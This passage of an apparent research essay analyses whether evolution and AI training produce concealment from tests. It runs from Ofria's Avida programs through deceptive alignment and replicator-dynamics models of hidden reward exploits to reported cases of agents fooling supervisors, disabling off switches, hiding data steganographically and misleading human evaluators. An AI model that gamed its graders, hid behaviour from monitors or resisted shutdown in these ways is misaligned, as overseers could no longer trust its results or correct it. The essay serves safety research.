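The programs that stopped copying in Ofria's test needed only for their copying to depend on the numbers they read in. The programs that did a task half the time needed only a switch whose setting varied from one run to the next. Neither kind could detect that there was a test. Avida tested each mutant as soon as the mutation occurred, so the mutant had not yet run anywhere else and could not compare the two environments.

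Hubinger and colleagues set three conditions for deceptive alignment, concerning what a model wants, knows and expects. Ofria's programs met none of them, but other features of the experiment served the same functions.

| What deceptive alignment requires of a model | What Ofria's programs had | What did the job instead |
|---|---|---|
| An objective that extends past the next change to its weights | Instructions to execute, and no objective | Fast copiers left more descendants in every generation |
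| A grasp of the selection it is under and of what that selection favours | A response to certain inputs, or a random switch | Avida deleted mutants that copied fast in the test |
| An expectation that the threat of modification will end | No expectations | Every mutant that passed did leave the test and run in the population |

The last column lists only facts about the programs' history or surroundings. A deceptively aligned model would have to represent such facts and act on them, and it could do so the first time anyone tested it. Ofria's programs could pass only because of what had happened to earlier programs in the same test.

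### Where the work of deceiving was done

In Avida, deletion and competition could together produce programs that hide fast copying from a test and copy fast everywhere else, even if nothing in the process knows what the test is like. Suppose a mutation makes a program stop copying whenever one particular binary digit of its input is the same as in the test. The program passes every test but fails to copy on half of its runs in the population. If it performs tasks that double its speed, it copies at the same rate as its slow ancestors, because 2 × ½ = 1. A descendant that stops only when two digits match fails on a quarter of its runs and copies at 2 × ¾ = 1.5 times the ancestral rate. With ten digits, it fails on one run in 1,024 and copies at very nearly twice the ancestral rate.

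Each refinement gives an immediate reproductive advantage, so selection can adjust the response until programs stop copying on almost exactly the test's inputs. Avida deletes the fast programs that keep copying on those inputs, and competition removes the ones that stop too often on other inputs. The surviving genomes reflect the test only because these variants died out, and no program ever compares the test with ordinary running.

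The philosopher Daniel Dennett uses the term "free-floating rationale" for a reason that explains a behaviour although nobody ever had it in mind. His main example, in *Intentional Systems in Cognitive Ethology* (Dennett, 1983), is the way many ground-nesting birds act as if they have a broken wing when a predator comes near the nest. To be a real deceiver, Dennett says, a bird would have to think that the predator will soon find its defenceless chicks unless something distracts it. The bird would also have to think that the predator would chase an adult only if it saw a reasonable chance of a catch, and that a broken wing would persuade it there was one. Dennett thinks it extremely unlikely that any bird reasons like this. He suggests that, more realistically, the bird sees a predator and feels a "tremendous urge to do that silly broken-wing dance".

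Dennett answers "Yes and no" to whether we should stop calling the bird's display deception. He doesn't attribute the rationale for the display to the individual bird, but that rationale still explains why the display exists and why predators provoke it, because the display evolved by fooling them. He therefore attributes the rationale to the "evolving genotype", and says that such a rationale is really there if it helps to predict things. For example, moths didn't think of putting eye spots on their wings, but we can predict that they will not have them where their only predators are bats, since bats would hardly notice.

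For Ofria's programs, the rationale would be to stop copying on certain numbers because Avida deletes programs that copy fast on them. This also predicts that the response should become useless if the test switches to other numbers, and that it should decay if the deletions stop, because a program would then lose a few runs for no benefit. Ofria's first repair, randomising the inputs, tested the first prediction. It helped, although the programs then evolved another way to pass. The second prediction would be easy to check by switching off the deletions and watching the population.

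Benzon (2015), in *In Search of Dennett's Free-Floating Rationales*, accepts most of this but objects to the term. He thinks the rationale is an idea in the minds of Dennett and other observers that corresponds to a pattern in how birds, chicks and predators interact. Calling it "free-floating" makes it sound like an extra object in the world. In a 2014 essay that Benzon quotes, Dennett replies to critics who suspect him of conjuring up ghosts that these reasons are no more ghostly than centres of gravity, which asteroids had before there were physicists to calculate them. The disagreement doesn't affect how either man expects the birds or the programs to behave.

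Jozdien (2023), in *Thoughts On (Solving) Deep Deception*, describes the deception as "a property of the environment and its overseer, more than of the organisms". The organisms did no thinking about how to deceive Ofria, so there was no system in the set-up where anyone could have looked for deceptive thoughts. Jozdien accepts that deceiving a person takes a lot of cognitive work, but argues that selection can do this work while it shapes a system, so the system never has to think about deceiving anyone.

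This is partly right. In a world without tests, one of the programs would still stop copying on certain numbers, but this would be a minor fault that concealed nothing. The fault amounts to concealment only because of the test, and it became common only because of the deletions. One reader's comment on the post lends this some support. The reader points out that Ofria's final repair changed the ordinary environment, which left the organisms nothing to gain by faking. Jozdien had thought Ofria was watching for trouble and shutting it down.

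Jozdien's "more than of the organisms" goes too far for the programs that responded to fixed inputs, because the instructions that stopped their copying were in their genomes. A researcher could have moved such a genome to another computer and seen it stop on the same numbers, or blanked out its instructions one at a time to find the ones responsible, as Lenski and colleagues did with EQU. Two programs could also live in the same environment, under the same overseer, and only one might have such instructions. Jozdien's claim better fits the programs that did a task half the time. Their code must have contained some source of variation, but that source needed no special connection with the test.

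A reader of Muehlhauser's post mentioned the Volkswagen emissions scandal as another case. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that recognised the conditions of an emissions test and cut pollution while the test lasted. The software had no more of a mind than Ofria's programs did, but its engineers knew what the inspectors would measure and planned accordingly. In both cases, searching the code could reveal instructions that make behaviour depend on the test. An investigator would have to find out how those instructions got there to learn whether anyone intended this.

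### What selection cannot do without foresight

Dennett (1993), in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, says that selection "can only filter". Selection will favour a suitable variant if mutation happens to produce one, but mutation does not respond to what would be suitable. Dennett agrees with the biologist Richard Lewontin that natural selection has no foresight. This puts two limits on the concealment it can produce.

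Selection can't adapt behaviour to a test that no ancestor has met. When Ofria randomised the inputs, stopping on the old ones no longer helped, and a different way of passing had to evolve under the new test. Old behaviour can still work in new circumstances, but only if they happen to resemble the old ones in the relevant way. A broken-wing display may fool a newly arrived species of predator if that species also chases injured birds. A program that does a task on half of its runs has an even chance of passing any test that checks for the task once, whatever the inputs. An agent that understands what tests are for, however, can use a description of a new test to prepare for it before anyone has run it.

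Selection also can't accept a loss now for the sake of a gain that has never yet been paid. Suppose a variant copies more slowly than its rivals by a fraction c in each generation, and will bring a large benefit after T generations. By then, its numbers relative to its rivals will have shrunk to

(1 − c)ᵀ

of what they were at the start. If c is 1%, that leaves 37% after 100 generations and 0.7% after 500. The size of the coming benefit does not appear in the formula, so even an enormous one does nothing to keep the variant in the population until it arrives. For an agent that can foresee the benefit, its size would be one of the main considerations.

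Evolution can reach a useful trait through harmful mutations. Lenski and colleagues found that in five of the 23 populations that evolved EQU, the hardest task, some mutations that were harmful when they appeared later served as stepping stones to it. In a population of only 3,600 programs, a harmful mutation can survive for a while by luck, or spread because it shares a genome with a useful one. Its future usefulness doesn't improve its chances, and harmful mutations that never become useful can persist in the same ways.

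The bird with the "broken" wing and the program that does a task half the time both seem to take a risk for a later reward. The bird might get caught, and Avida might delete the program. But in both cases the reward had already come many times in earlier generations, when birds that took the risk raised more chicks and programs that got through the test multiplied afterwards.

The grid example from Hubinger and colleagues shows how foresight differs from selection. Their agent goes to corner A in the two training runs so that it can go to corner B in the three that follow. In a population of agents with fixed habits and no foresight, selection acting only during the first two runs would remove the agents that go straight to B. It would not affect the balance between agents that always go to A and agents that switch to B on the third run, because both do the same thing while selection lasts.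 Any switchers would be there by accident, and they would spread only if reaching B also led to more copies and the whole cycle repeated, which is roughly what happened in Avida. The agent in the original example needs no earlier cycles, because it can work out the advantage beforehand.

Dennett would resist drawing a sharp line here. He compares selection with an intelligent designer and finds only differences of degree. Some engineers are dull and stuck in their habits, and will adopt a good solution only if one happens to occur to them. Others have brilliant insights, though no system, human or otherwise, tracks good reasons perfectly. This is a fair warning against treating foresight as all or nothing. Some systems may well be able to anticipate a test slightly different from those they have met, but no more than that. Ofria's programs anticipated nothing, so they were not borderline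 cases of this kind.

### Was it a treacherous turn?

Muehlhauser thought that the programs had made a treacherous turn. When Mark Xu (2021) shared the post on LessWrong under its original title, *Treacherous turns in the wild*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objected to the label. He considered it obvious that faster copying would evolve. He argued that experimenters who suppress fast copiers in the test but otherwise ignore them only add selection pressure towards whatever the test fails to detect. To him, this showed a familiar lesson from safety engineering, that people who don't learn from near misses will eventually have a serious accident. But in a real treacherous turn, he said, "you don't get this kind of warning."

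His first point is half right. Ofria built the test because he expected faster copiers to evolve, but the way they got past it surprised him.

Neel Nanda replied that toy results like this were exactly the warning one should expect. A superintelligence might give no warning, but if AI improves gradually and a treacherous turn is coming, he thought collecting failed attempts by less capable systems would be a good way to get people to take the danger seriously. He hoped these would be more sophisticated than Ofria's case.

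Hatfield-Dodds then explained that he would expect a treacherous turn to involve some planning and some modelling of humans, and this case had neither. He mainly objected that neither the organisms nor evolution was enough like an agent for the phrase to be a useful guide to intuition. He also called the case a simple example of a "nearest unblocked strategy", a term from discussions of how to stop unwanted behaviour in AI. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes what can happen when some criterion ranks option X as best and the designers add a penalty that they think rules out everything like X. The next-best option may then be the one most similar to X that does not trigger the penalty.

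This fits both ways Ofria's programs got past his test. The main difference is that Arbital's criterion can rank options before anyone tries them, whereas selection could act on a variant only after mutation had produced it. But a strategy can be both the nearest unblocked one and a treacherous turn. In Bostrom's scenario, people would stop an unfriendly AI if it showed its aims immediately, so it takes the next best option and shows them later.

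Nobody in the exchange claims that any of the programs planned anything, and most of the remaining dispute is about what "treacherous turn" means. Muehlhauser defines it by what the system does, while Hatfield-Dodds uses it for something close to Bostrom's scenario. Even Muehlhauser's definition doesn't cover every program in the story. It requires a system to behave differently when it detects a test, and the programs that did a task half the time did not.

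Hatfield-Dodds and Nanda also disagree about whether a planned treacherous turn would come with a warning, which is a question of fact. Ofria got his warning because selection has no foresight. Concealment could spread only if the programs that hid fast copying from the test also copied fast in the population, so he could see the rates rising while the concealment was still evolving. A system that plans would not need this history and could behave perfectly until the first time it mattered, which supports Hatfield-Dodds. Nanda hopes that weaker planners will try the same thing earlier and fail visibly. That may well happen. Ofria's programs warn us that selection can exploit the gaps in a behavioural test, but they can't be an early example of a planner failing, because they did not plan.

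## Does gradient descent select for concealment as evolution did?

Ofria's programs evolved concealment because copying fast outside the test left them more descendants. Ordinary training offers no such benefit, because what a network does outside training does not affect its updates. If the network lacks foresight, training can favour concealment only if the gains from concealment somehow affect those updates.

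### What varies, what counts and what stays

Reinforcement learning uses one network that tries out actions, rather than a population of programs. A program gives each attempt a score called a reward, and the updates make high-scoring actions more likely. The competing variants are the different actions the network might take in the same situation.

| | Ofria's experiment | Reinforcement learning |
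|---|---|---|
| What varies | Instructions in copied programs | Actions that one network tries |
| What counts | Copying in the test and copying in the population | Reward in training |
| What stays | Programs that pass the test and outbreed their neighbours | Changes to the weights that make rewarded actions more likely |
| Effect of behaviour outside the test or training | More or fewer descendants | None |

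Evolution finds improvements by chance, while gradient descent calculates which way to go, but this difference matters less than it seems. In *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) analysed a procedure that trains a single network by mutation. It adds a small random number to every weight and measures the change in the loss, ΔU. It keeps the mutation if the loss doesn't rise, and otherwise keeps it with probability e^(−βΔU), where β sets how strict the procedure is. As the mutations get smaller, the average path over many runs approaches gradient descent with a step size of βσ²/2, where σ is the typical size of a mutation. Single runs vary randomly around that path. In simulations, the match also held for mutations of realistic size, in both shallow and deep networks.

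The proof covers one network and very small mutations, and Whitelam and colleagues say that it does not extend to more complicated schemes with whole populations. Avida uses such a population, which can carry harmful mutations that later prove useful, whereas gradient descent can build only on the network's current weights. The proof does show that blind variation does not separate evolution from gradient descent, so the more important difference is what each process measures.

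### The equation that links selection to training

Evolutionary game theory, which studies how competing strategies spread through a population, describes selection with the replicator equation:

dπᵢ/dt = πᵢ(rᵢ − r̄)

Here πᵢ is the share of the population that uses strategy i, rᵢ is that strategy's payoff, and r̄ is the average payoff. A strategy spreads if its payoff is above average, and it gains share faster when it is already more common. For a network, πᵢ is the probability of choosing action i, and rᵢ is that action's average reward.

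The same equation describes one kind of training. A network usually computes a number ηᵢ for each action and converts these numbers into probabilities with a function called softmax, πᵢ = e^(ηᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(ηⱼ). When the numbers change, the probabilities change at the rate

dπᵢ/dt = πᵢ(dηᵢ/dt − Σⱼ πⱼ dηⱼ/dt)

Natural policy gradient measures the size of a step by how much it changes the probabilities rather than the numbers behind them. By that measure, the average reward rises most steeply when each number increases at a rate equal to its action's reward, dηᵢ/dt = rᵢ. Substituting this into the formula above gives the replicator equation.

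Hennes, Morrill and colleagues extended the link to neural networks in *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019). They showed that replicator dynamics corresponds to using the natural gradient for the softmax step and the ordinary gradient for the rest of the network. *Wasserstein Flow Meets Replicator Dynamics* (2021) reports that PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, also follows replicator dynamics in the limit of very small steps.

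Ordinary policy gradient is slower to pick up rare actions. Its rule is dηᵢ/dt = πᵢ(rᵢ − r̄), so if the network almost never chooses an action, that action's logit ηᵢ hardly changes, however high its reward. Hennes and colleagues designed their algorithm to remove this limitation.

### How a rare exploit can take over

The numbers in this example are only an illustration. Suppose a model can handle a task in three ways. Honest work earns 0.6 on average. An obvious exploit, which is a trick for getting the reward without doing the task, averages 0.2 because the grader often catches it. A hidden exploit, which the grader never notices, earns 1. At the start, the model does honest work 90% of the time, uses the obvious exploit 9.99% of the time and uses the hidden one 0.01% of the time. The replicator equation then gives these shares:

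| Time | Honest work | Obvious exploit | Hidden exploit | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9.99% | 0.01% | 0.56 |
| 10 | 99.2% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.60 |
| 20 | 75.1% | under 0.01% | 24.9% | 0.70 |
| 30 | 5.2% | under 0.01% | 94.8% | 0.98 |

The share of honest work rises at first because the obvious exploit dies out, and it peaks at 99.3% around time 9. A developer who looked at the model then would think training was going very well. But the share of the hidden exploit starts at 1/9,000 of the share of honest work, and that ratio grows by a factor of e^(0.4t), so the two shares are equal after ln 9000 / 0.4, or about 23 time units, without any planning by the model.

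If the hidden exploit's share is exactly zero, it stays at zero, because its growth rate is proportional to its share. Real training also samples a limited number of attempts. An action with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has a 90% chance of never appearing in the first 1,000 attempts, and training can't reward it until it appears. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) reports this effect in language models deciding whether to abandon a familiar action after it failed. When the researchers made switching rare in the text the models first learned from, reinforcement learning did not discover it and made it even rarer.

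Evolution can recover a lost variant through a later mutation that reintroduces it. A network's actions share weights, so training one behaviour can also make a lost one more likely again. The replicator equation leaves out this effect of shared weights.

How quickly the hidden exploit catches up depends heavily on the algorithm. With the ordinary policy gradient and the same numbers, it takes nearly four million time units instead of 23. While the obvious exploit declines, honest work pulls further ahead, and the hidden exploit's share falls below one in a million before it recovers. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) proves that in any mixture of fixed behaviours where one earns the most reward, that behaviour eventually wins. The hidden exploit therefore still wins here, but few training runs would last long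 enough for that to happen.

If honest work also earned 1, the hidden exploit would stay at 1/9,000 of the share of honest work under the replicator equation. Under the ordinary gradient, that ratio would fall. Barzdukas and colleagues show that when several behaviours tie for the best reward, the more common ones gain share relative to the rarer ones. Hidden exploits therefore have their biggest advantage on tasks where honest work often fails.

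### Why behaviour outside training makes no difference

The hidden exploit spreads in this example because training rewards it. Ofria's programs got their reward in the population instead. The earlier formula for programs that, with probability p, did a task that made them faster was (1 − p)(1 + ps)ⁿ, where the second factor was their gain in the population. A network's behaviour outside training contributes nothing to the gradient, so the second factor disappears, leaving 1 − p, which is highest when p is zero.

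Two networks that behave identically in training receive the same reward, even if one of them misbehaves elsewhere. The gradient therefore neither favours nor removes bad behaviour outside training.

Barzdukas and colleagues demonstrated what this can lead to with a small language model. They taught it to answer questions as one of two characters. Alice answers multiple-choice questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, while Bob does the opposite. Apart from the labels, the two sets of questions are identical. The model first learned to answer as each character about half the time. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers on the A questions alone. After this training, the model answered as Alice almost every time, whereas training on the B questions instead made it answer as Bob. With training on A, its accuracy on A rose from 40% to 63%, and its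 accuracy on B fell from 40% to zero.

Training did not penalise correct answers to B questions. The model stopped giving them because the researchers had paired the only available behaviour that did well on A questions with a refusal to answer B questions. If they had included a third character who answered everything, that character would have received as much reward as Alice on the A questions, so the reward would not have favoured Alice. The experiment shows that training can strengthen bad behaviour it never tests, but only if that behaviour is already linked to something that is rewarded.

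In the classic argument for deceptive alignment, foresight connects gains after training to behavior during training. The model acts on the gain it expects later, and the gradient reinforces those actions. A model with the wrong goal could then score as well as an honest one, whereas without foresight it would reveal its goal and lose reward. But foresight doesn't give the deceptive model an advantage over an honest model with the same score. Whether training produces one or the other would depend on other things, such as how easily each can develop from the network's starting point.

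### How concealment could pay without foresight

Training can include both a test and a reward for evading it. Suppose a grader carefully checks half of the tasks, and a feature of the input reveals which ones. Honest work earns a reward of 0.6 on every task, while exploiting the grader earns 1 on unchecked tasks and 0 on checked ones. A model that always exploits the grader averages 0.5, and an honest model averages 0.6. A model that exploits the grader on unchecked tasks and works honestly on the rest averages 0.8. Both kinds of task count towards the reward, so the gradient favours a model whose behaviour depends on the cue. This is very close to Ofria's experiment with fixed inputs.

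His programs' other strategy, randomly choosing whether to do a task, does not work here. A model that can't tell the tasks apart and exploits a fraction p of the time scores 0.6 − 0.1p on average, so it does best by never exploiting. The grader scores each attempt separately, so getting past it once brings no lasting gain. If the grader checked fewer than 40% of the tasks, exploiting every time would score higher than honest work, but a model that did so would be easy to catch.

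Retraining on data from real use can create another loop. If developers train the next version of a model on answers that users rated highly, a behaviour that users like but testers would penalise brings a benefit outside testing. A model that shows the behaviour only to users keeps that benefit and avoids the penalty.

Retraining can also correct failures found in use, but only those that have already appeared. Barzdukas and colleagues illustrate this with questions labelled by year. They taught a model three behaviours, each of which was to answer questions up to a cutoff year (2024, 2025 or 2026) and refuse all later ones. At first, the model used the 2024 cutoff 78% of the time. After training on questions from 2025, it used the 2025 cutoff 81% of the time, and after further training on 2026, it used the 2026 cutoff 96% of the time. It refused the 2027 questions throughout. That failure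 was inevitable, because all three behaviours involved refusing questions from 2027, but the experiment does show that each round of training moved the refusals to a later year instead of removing them.

Developers also select among whole models, and this resembles Ofria's procedure most closely. Suppose that of 1,000 candidate models, 900 are sound, 90 have an unwanted trait that shows up in tests, and 10 have the trait but hide it. Testing removes the 90. The models that hide the trait rise from 1% of the total to 1.1% (10 of 910), and every remaining model with the trait is hiding it. But the ratio of these models to sound ones has not changed.

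Concealment can spread if the trait it hides is useful. Suppose developers build each generation of models from the last, and the trait makes a model 1.5 times as likely to be chosen, perhaps because users find it more engaging. If later models inherit both the trait and its concealment, the share that hides it reaches 39% after ten rounds, rather than staying at 1.1% as it would without that advantage. Ofria and his colleagues could run a thousand generations in a single experiment, but AI developers go through far fewer, so the advantage would have to be large to have much effect.

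### Agents that behaved well only in simulation

A benefit outside the test is still not enough to select for concealment if the learning algorithm doesn't connect it with behaviour in the test. A reader of Muehlhauser's post suggested an experiment that shows this. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) gave simple agents a choice between doing a task in a simulation and doing it in reality, where "reality" was just another state in the program. One time in ten, the agent ended up in the place it had not chosen. Completing the task properly earned 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in the reward earned 1 and 3.

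When an agent entered reality, a supervisor program checked what it would do in the simulation. If it would exploit there, the supervisor forced it to abort, with a penalty of 3. An agent could therefore earn the most reward by completing the task properly in simulation and exploiting in reality. Langlois and Everitt trained four algorithms 100 times each, for ten million steps, and every run of the same algorithm ended with the same behaviour. The average rewards in this table follow from the rules above.

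| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Completes the task | Exploits | 2.7 |

An agent that chose reality and always completed the task would have averaged 1.8. Only the evolution strategy did better, and it needed far more training than the others.

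The algorithms differ in how they assign credit for a reward. Q-learning estimates how much reward follows each action the agent carries out, so when the supervisor replaces "exploit" with "abort", the loss counts against aborting. Occasionally, a random exploratory choice satisfies the supervisor, so the exploit goes ahead and the agent earns 3. Q-learning therefore rates exploiting in reality very highly and keeps choosing it, although the supervisor nearly always replaces it with "abort". Virtual Sarsa learns the same behaviour through a slightly different calculation. Empirical Sarsa takes into account that entering reality usually ends in an abort, so it stays in the simulation. The evolution strategy varies the agent's whole set of tendencies and compares total rewards instead of rating individual actions, so good behaviour in simulation gets credit for what it makes possible in reality.

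Langlois and Everitt call this a kind of treacherous turn, in which the agent "intentionally performs sub-optimally" to fool the supervisor. "Intentionally" is too strong, because the agent is a small table of numbers, one for each action in each situation, and has no representation of the supervisor. This is functional deception, produced by selection on total reward.

They also call Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably the best of the four, despite earning the least, because they make the flaw in the reward obvious. But algorithms that overlook interference also overlook it when it is harmful. In two other tasks, the evolution strategy and Empirical Sarsa learned to disable an off switch and to avoid a bottle of whisky that would have made their later actions random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone and drank the whisky.

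None of the four is the policy-gradient method behind the replicator equation. Langlois and Everitt tried a basic version of it, REINFORCE, on a different task, where it behaved unlike all the others, and they left a full analysis to later work. The rules of the simulation task do suggest what it would do there. Take an agent that chooses reality and tries to exploit there, and let e be its probability of exploiting in simulation. Its average reward is

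0.9(3 − 6e) + 0.1e = 2.7 − 5.3e

The exact gradient of this total would reduce e and so lead to concealment, as the evolution strategy did. But REINFORCE credits a reward only to the actions the agent took in that episode, and the action the supervisor simulates is not one of them. REINFORCE would therefore follow only the gradient of the 0.1e term, which would increase e. The agent would learn to exploit in simulation, and the supervisor would catch it. This prediction assumes that each situation has its own parameters. In a large network, where situations share weights, learning to behave well in one could carry over to the other.

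### Is evolution a fair comparison?

Some researchers think people draw too many conclusions about AI from evolution. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) criticises one argument for a "sharp left turn", a sudden jump in an AI's abilities. The argument is that evolution produced human brains that learn far faster than it does, so gradient descent may produce something inside a network that gains abilities far faster than training can add them. Pope objects that evolution worked under an unusual handicap. Animals learn a great deal during their lives, but that learning is lost when they die, and each generation's successes only slightly change the balance of inherited traits. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* replies that part of this account is misleading about evolutionary history.

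Ofria's case doesn't depend on who is right about that, because his programs learned nothing during their lives and so didn't involve a fast learner inside a slow one. Pope's approach is still useful here. If a special feature of evolution explains an outcome, we should expect the same outcome in AI training only where training shares that feature. For concealment, the feature is a benefit that comes from outside the test, and most training lacks it unless one of the loops described above supplies it.

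Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works on brain-like AI, objects to the comparison for another reason. Evolution had to find the brain's learning algorithm by trial and error, whereas he expects people to write the learning algorithms of advanced AI themselves. Learning within a lifetime would then be a better comparison than evolution. But animals can learn concealment within a lifetime too. One commenter on Muehlhauser's post remarked that dogs follow the rules more when someone is watching. A dog can learn to steal food only when its owner is out, because it can tell whether the owner is there, and it gets punished if the owner is there and a meal if not. The dog learns from both situations, as Ofria's programs evolved under both, while a network learns only from the situations its developers include in training.

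## Has training produced concealment that nobody planned?

Developers have several times unintentionally rewarded networks for hiding something, and the networks learned to hide it. The simplest cases date from 2017 and involve networks that had no way of representing a test. Language models can represent tests, and recent ones sometimes write about graders and hidden checks as they work. This makes it harder to tell whether a model is responding to a familiar cue or has worked out what a test is for. If a model's written reasoning mentions the test, that is some evidence that the model has worked it out, but the evidence is weaker if a learned response to a cue would have led to the same behaviour.

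### Networks that could not represent a test

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots on people's judgments instead of a hand-written reward. From time to time, a person watched two short clips of a robot's behaviour and chose the one that came closer to the goal. A program then fitted a reward function to these choices, and reinforcement learning trained the robot to score well on it. Christiano, Leike and colleagues report in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that people had to judge less than 1% of what the robots did. The fitted function graded the rest. About 900 judgments were enough to teach a simulated figure to do a backflip.

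OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to be grasping it. The evaluators couldn't tell from a flat image how far away the hand was. The reward function fitted to their judgments would therefore have given this position about the same score as a real grasp, which is presumably much harder to learn. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

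The robot produced no written reasoning. It had no reason to act differently when nobody was watching, so it needed no cue. OpenAI gives no figures, so this is an anecdote, like Ofria's, but it is easy to believe because the reward could measure only whether the behaviour looked right.

Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, took measurements of a less obvious case. CycleGAN is a method that trains two networks together. In their experiment, a network F turned aerial photographs into street maps, and a network G turned maps into photographs. The training data contained about 1,000 photographs and 1,000 maps but did not match them up, so training relied on two requirements instead. The images had to look real to two further networks, called discriminators, which learned to tell generated images from genuine ones. And an image that went through both networks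 had to come out as it went in. For a photograph x, the loss therefore included

‖G(F(x)) − x‖

which measures how far the reconstructed photograph is from the original. A similar term covered maps.

These requirements conflict because a map leaves out most of the detail in a photograph. Photographs with different trees and roof colours can correspond to the same map, so an ordinary map doesn't contain enough information for G to restore the original photograph. CycleGAN restored it anyway. In one example, it exactly reproduced a pattern of black dots on a white roof that was plain grey in the map.

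Chu and colleagues found that F had stored the missing detail in faint variations between neighbouring pixels. They added random noise to the maps and measured the average change in the reconstructions over 50 photographs. Noise of about three brightness levels out of 256, too weak to see, changed the reconstructions almost as much as far stronger noise did. But noise that varied smoothly from pixel to pixel had very little effect, so most of the information was not in the shapes that a person sees on the map. Saving the map as an ordinary JPEG file destroyed the reconstruction.

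A signal this faint can hold a lot of data. A 256 by 256 pixel image with three colour values per pixel contains 196,608 numbers. If a network shifts each number up or down by one level, it can store 196,608 bits, or about 25 kilobytes, without visibly changing the image.

The discriminators acted as a screening test because they penalised maps that looked wrong. The reconstruction term in the same loss rewarded hiding the detail, so gradient descent could respond to both at once. As training went on, G also became more sensitive, so smaller changes to a map were enough to make it produce a given photograph. Neither network needed a cue, because the hidden signal could be in every map, and neither produced reasoning that could have mentioned a test. Chu and colleagues proposed adding a spare channel to the map to hold the leftover detail openly, but they had not yet tried it. Like Ofria's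 final repair, this would remove the advantage of hiding instead of making the test stricter.

The third case from 2017 involves more cognition. For *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues collected 5,808 negotiations in which two people divided some books, hats and balls. The items were worth ten points in total to each person, but neither could see how the other valued them. If they failed to agree, both got nothing.

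The researchers first trained a network to imitate these conversations. They then used reinforcement learning, making the network bargain with a fixed copy of the imitator and strengthening the messages that led to good deals. They also added a planning procedure, in which the agent drafted ten possible messages, simulated five complete continuations of each and sent the message with the best average result. With both improvements, the agent beat the imitator by 8.3 points to 4.2. Against people, it reached a deal in only 57% of negotiations, and in those it scored slightly higher than its partners, by 8.0 to 7.1.

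Lewis and colleagues write that their agents "learnt to deceive" because in numerous cases they showed interest in an item that was worthless to them and later gave it up as if this were a concession. In their printed example, the agent valued two hats at five points each and everything else at zero. It first asked for everything except the ball. When the human refused, it offered the books as well, kept the hats and got all ten points.

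An agent with a habit of asking for too much and then backing down would produce the same conversation, even if it had no idea what the other side believed. Lewis and colleagues don't count the cases or compare them with how often the plain imitator asked for worthless items, so it is unclear whether training for reward made them more common. Unlike Ofria's programs, the agent in the example could look ahead, but the researchers had built in that ability. It wrote no reasoning, and there was no test to mention. Like the Lausanne robots, it hid information from a competitor.

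### Language models trained on approval

Developers later applied the method used on the robot hand to language models, under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If people can't tell a right answer from one that only looks right, the training rewards both alike.

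*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured the consequences with two small language models. One answered questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs. The researchers gave 35 people three minutes to judge each answer, and gave ten computing and engineering students ten minutes to judge each program. All the judges earned more for correct judgments, and none knew whether a model had produced an output before or after RLHF.

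They tried two reward models on the questions. One had learned from careful judgments of answers to the same kind of question, and the other from a public website where users compare chatbots. In all three experiments, people approved of the outputs more often after training, but the outputs were hardly any more accurate.

| Experiment | Rise in approval | Judgments that were wrong | Wrong outputs that people accepted |
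|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specialised reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The evaluators hadn't become lazier, since they used the full three minutes on the questions before and after training and spent slightly longer on the programs after it. When the researchers rewarded correctness itself, accuracy improved and the wrong outputs misled people much less often. This suggests the fault was in what the reward measured.

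Before RLHF, the models' arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards the arguments were more consistent, and the models invented more convincing evidence. Their incorrect programs became more tangled and often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

The arguments fit the definition of functional deception fairly well, because the reward models had learned from people and probably shared some of their weaknesses. The programs fit it less well. The researchers had noticed that evaluators mostly wrote a few simple checks, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest checks from a larger set. Training could therefore favour programs that worked on easy inputs and failed on hard ones. But nobody read the programs during training, so confusing readers can't be the reason the tangled code spread. The tangled code must have been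 a by-product, although it made the evaluators' job harder.

These models wrote only an answer with an argument, or a program, with no separate reasoning in which they could have mentioned a test. They didn't need a cue that they were being tested, since the same habits would earn approval from anyone with the same weaknesses. The researchers tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when it saw a trigger, but it did little better than chance on these models. They may have had no intention to deceive, or the detector may only work on models like the one with the trigger.

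*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a model whose behaviour did come to depend on a cue. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played its users and rated its replies, and the researchers repeatedly trained it on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings.

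In one setting, users talked to the model as if to a therapist about temptations such as drugs or theft. Most rewarded sensible advice, but some gave better ratings if the model encouraged them to give in. A short description of each user said whether they were independent or easily led. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage those users and went on giving the others appropriate advice. The result also held when the descriptions did not call these users gullible.

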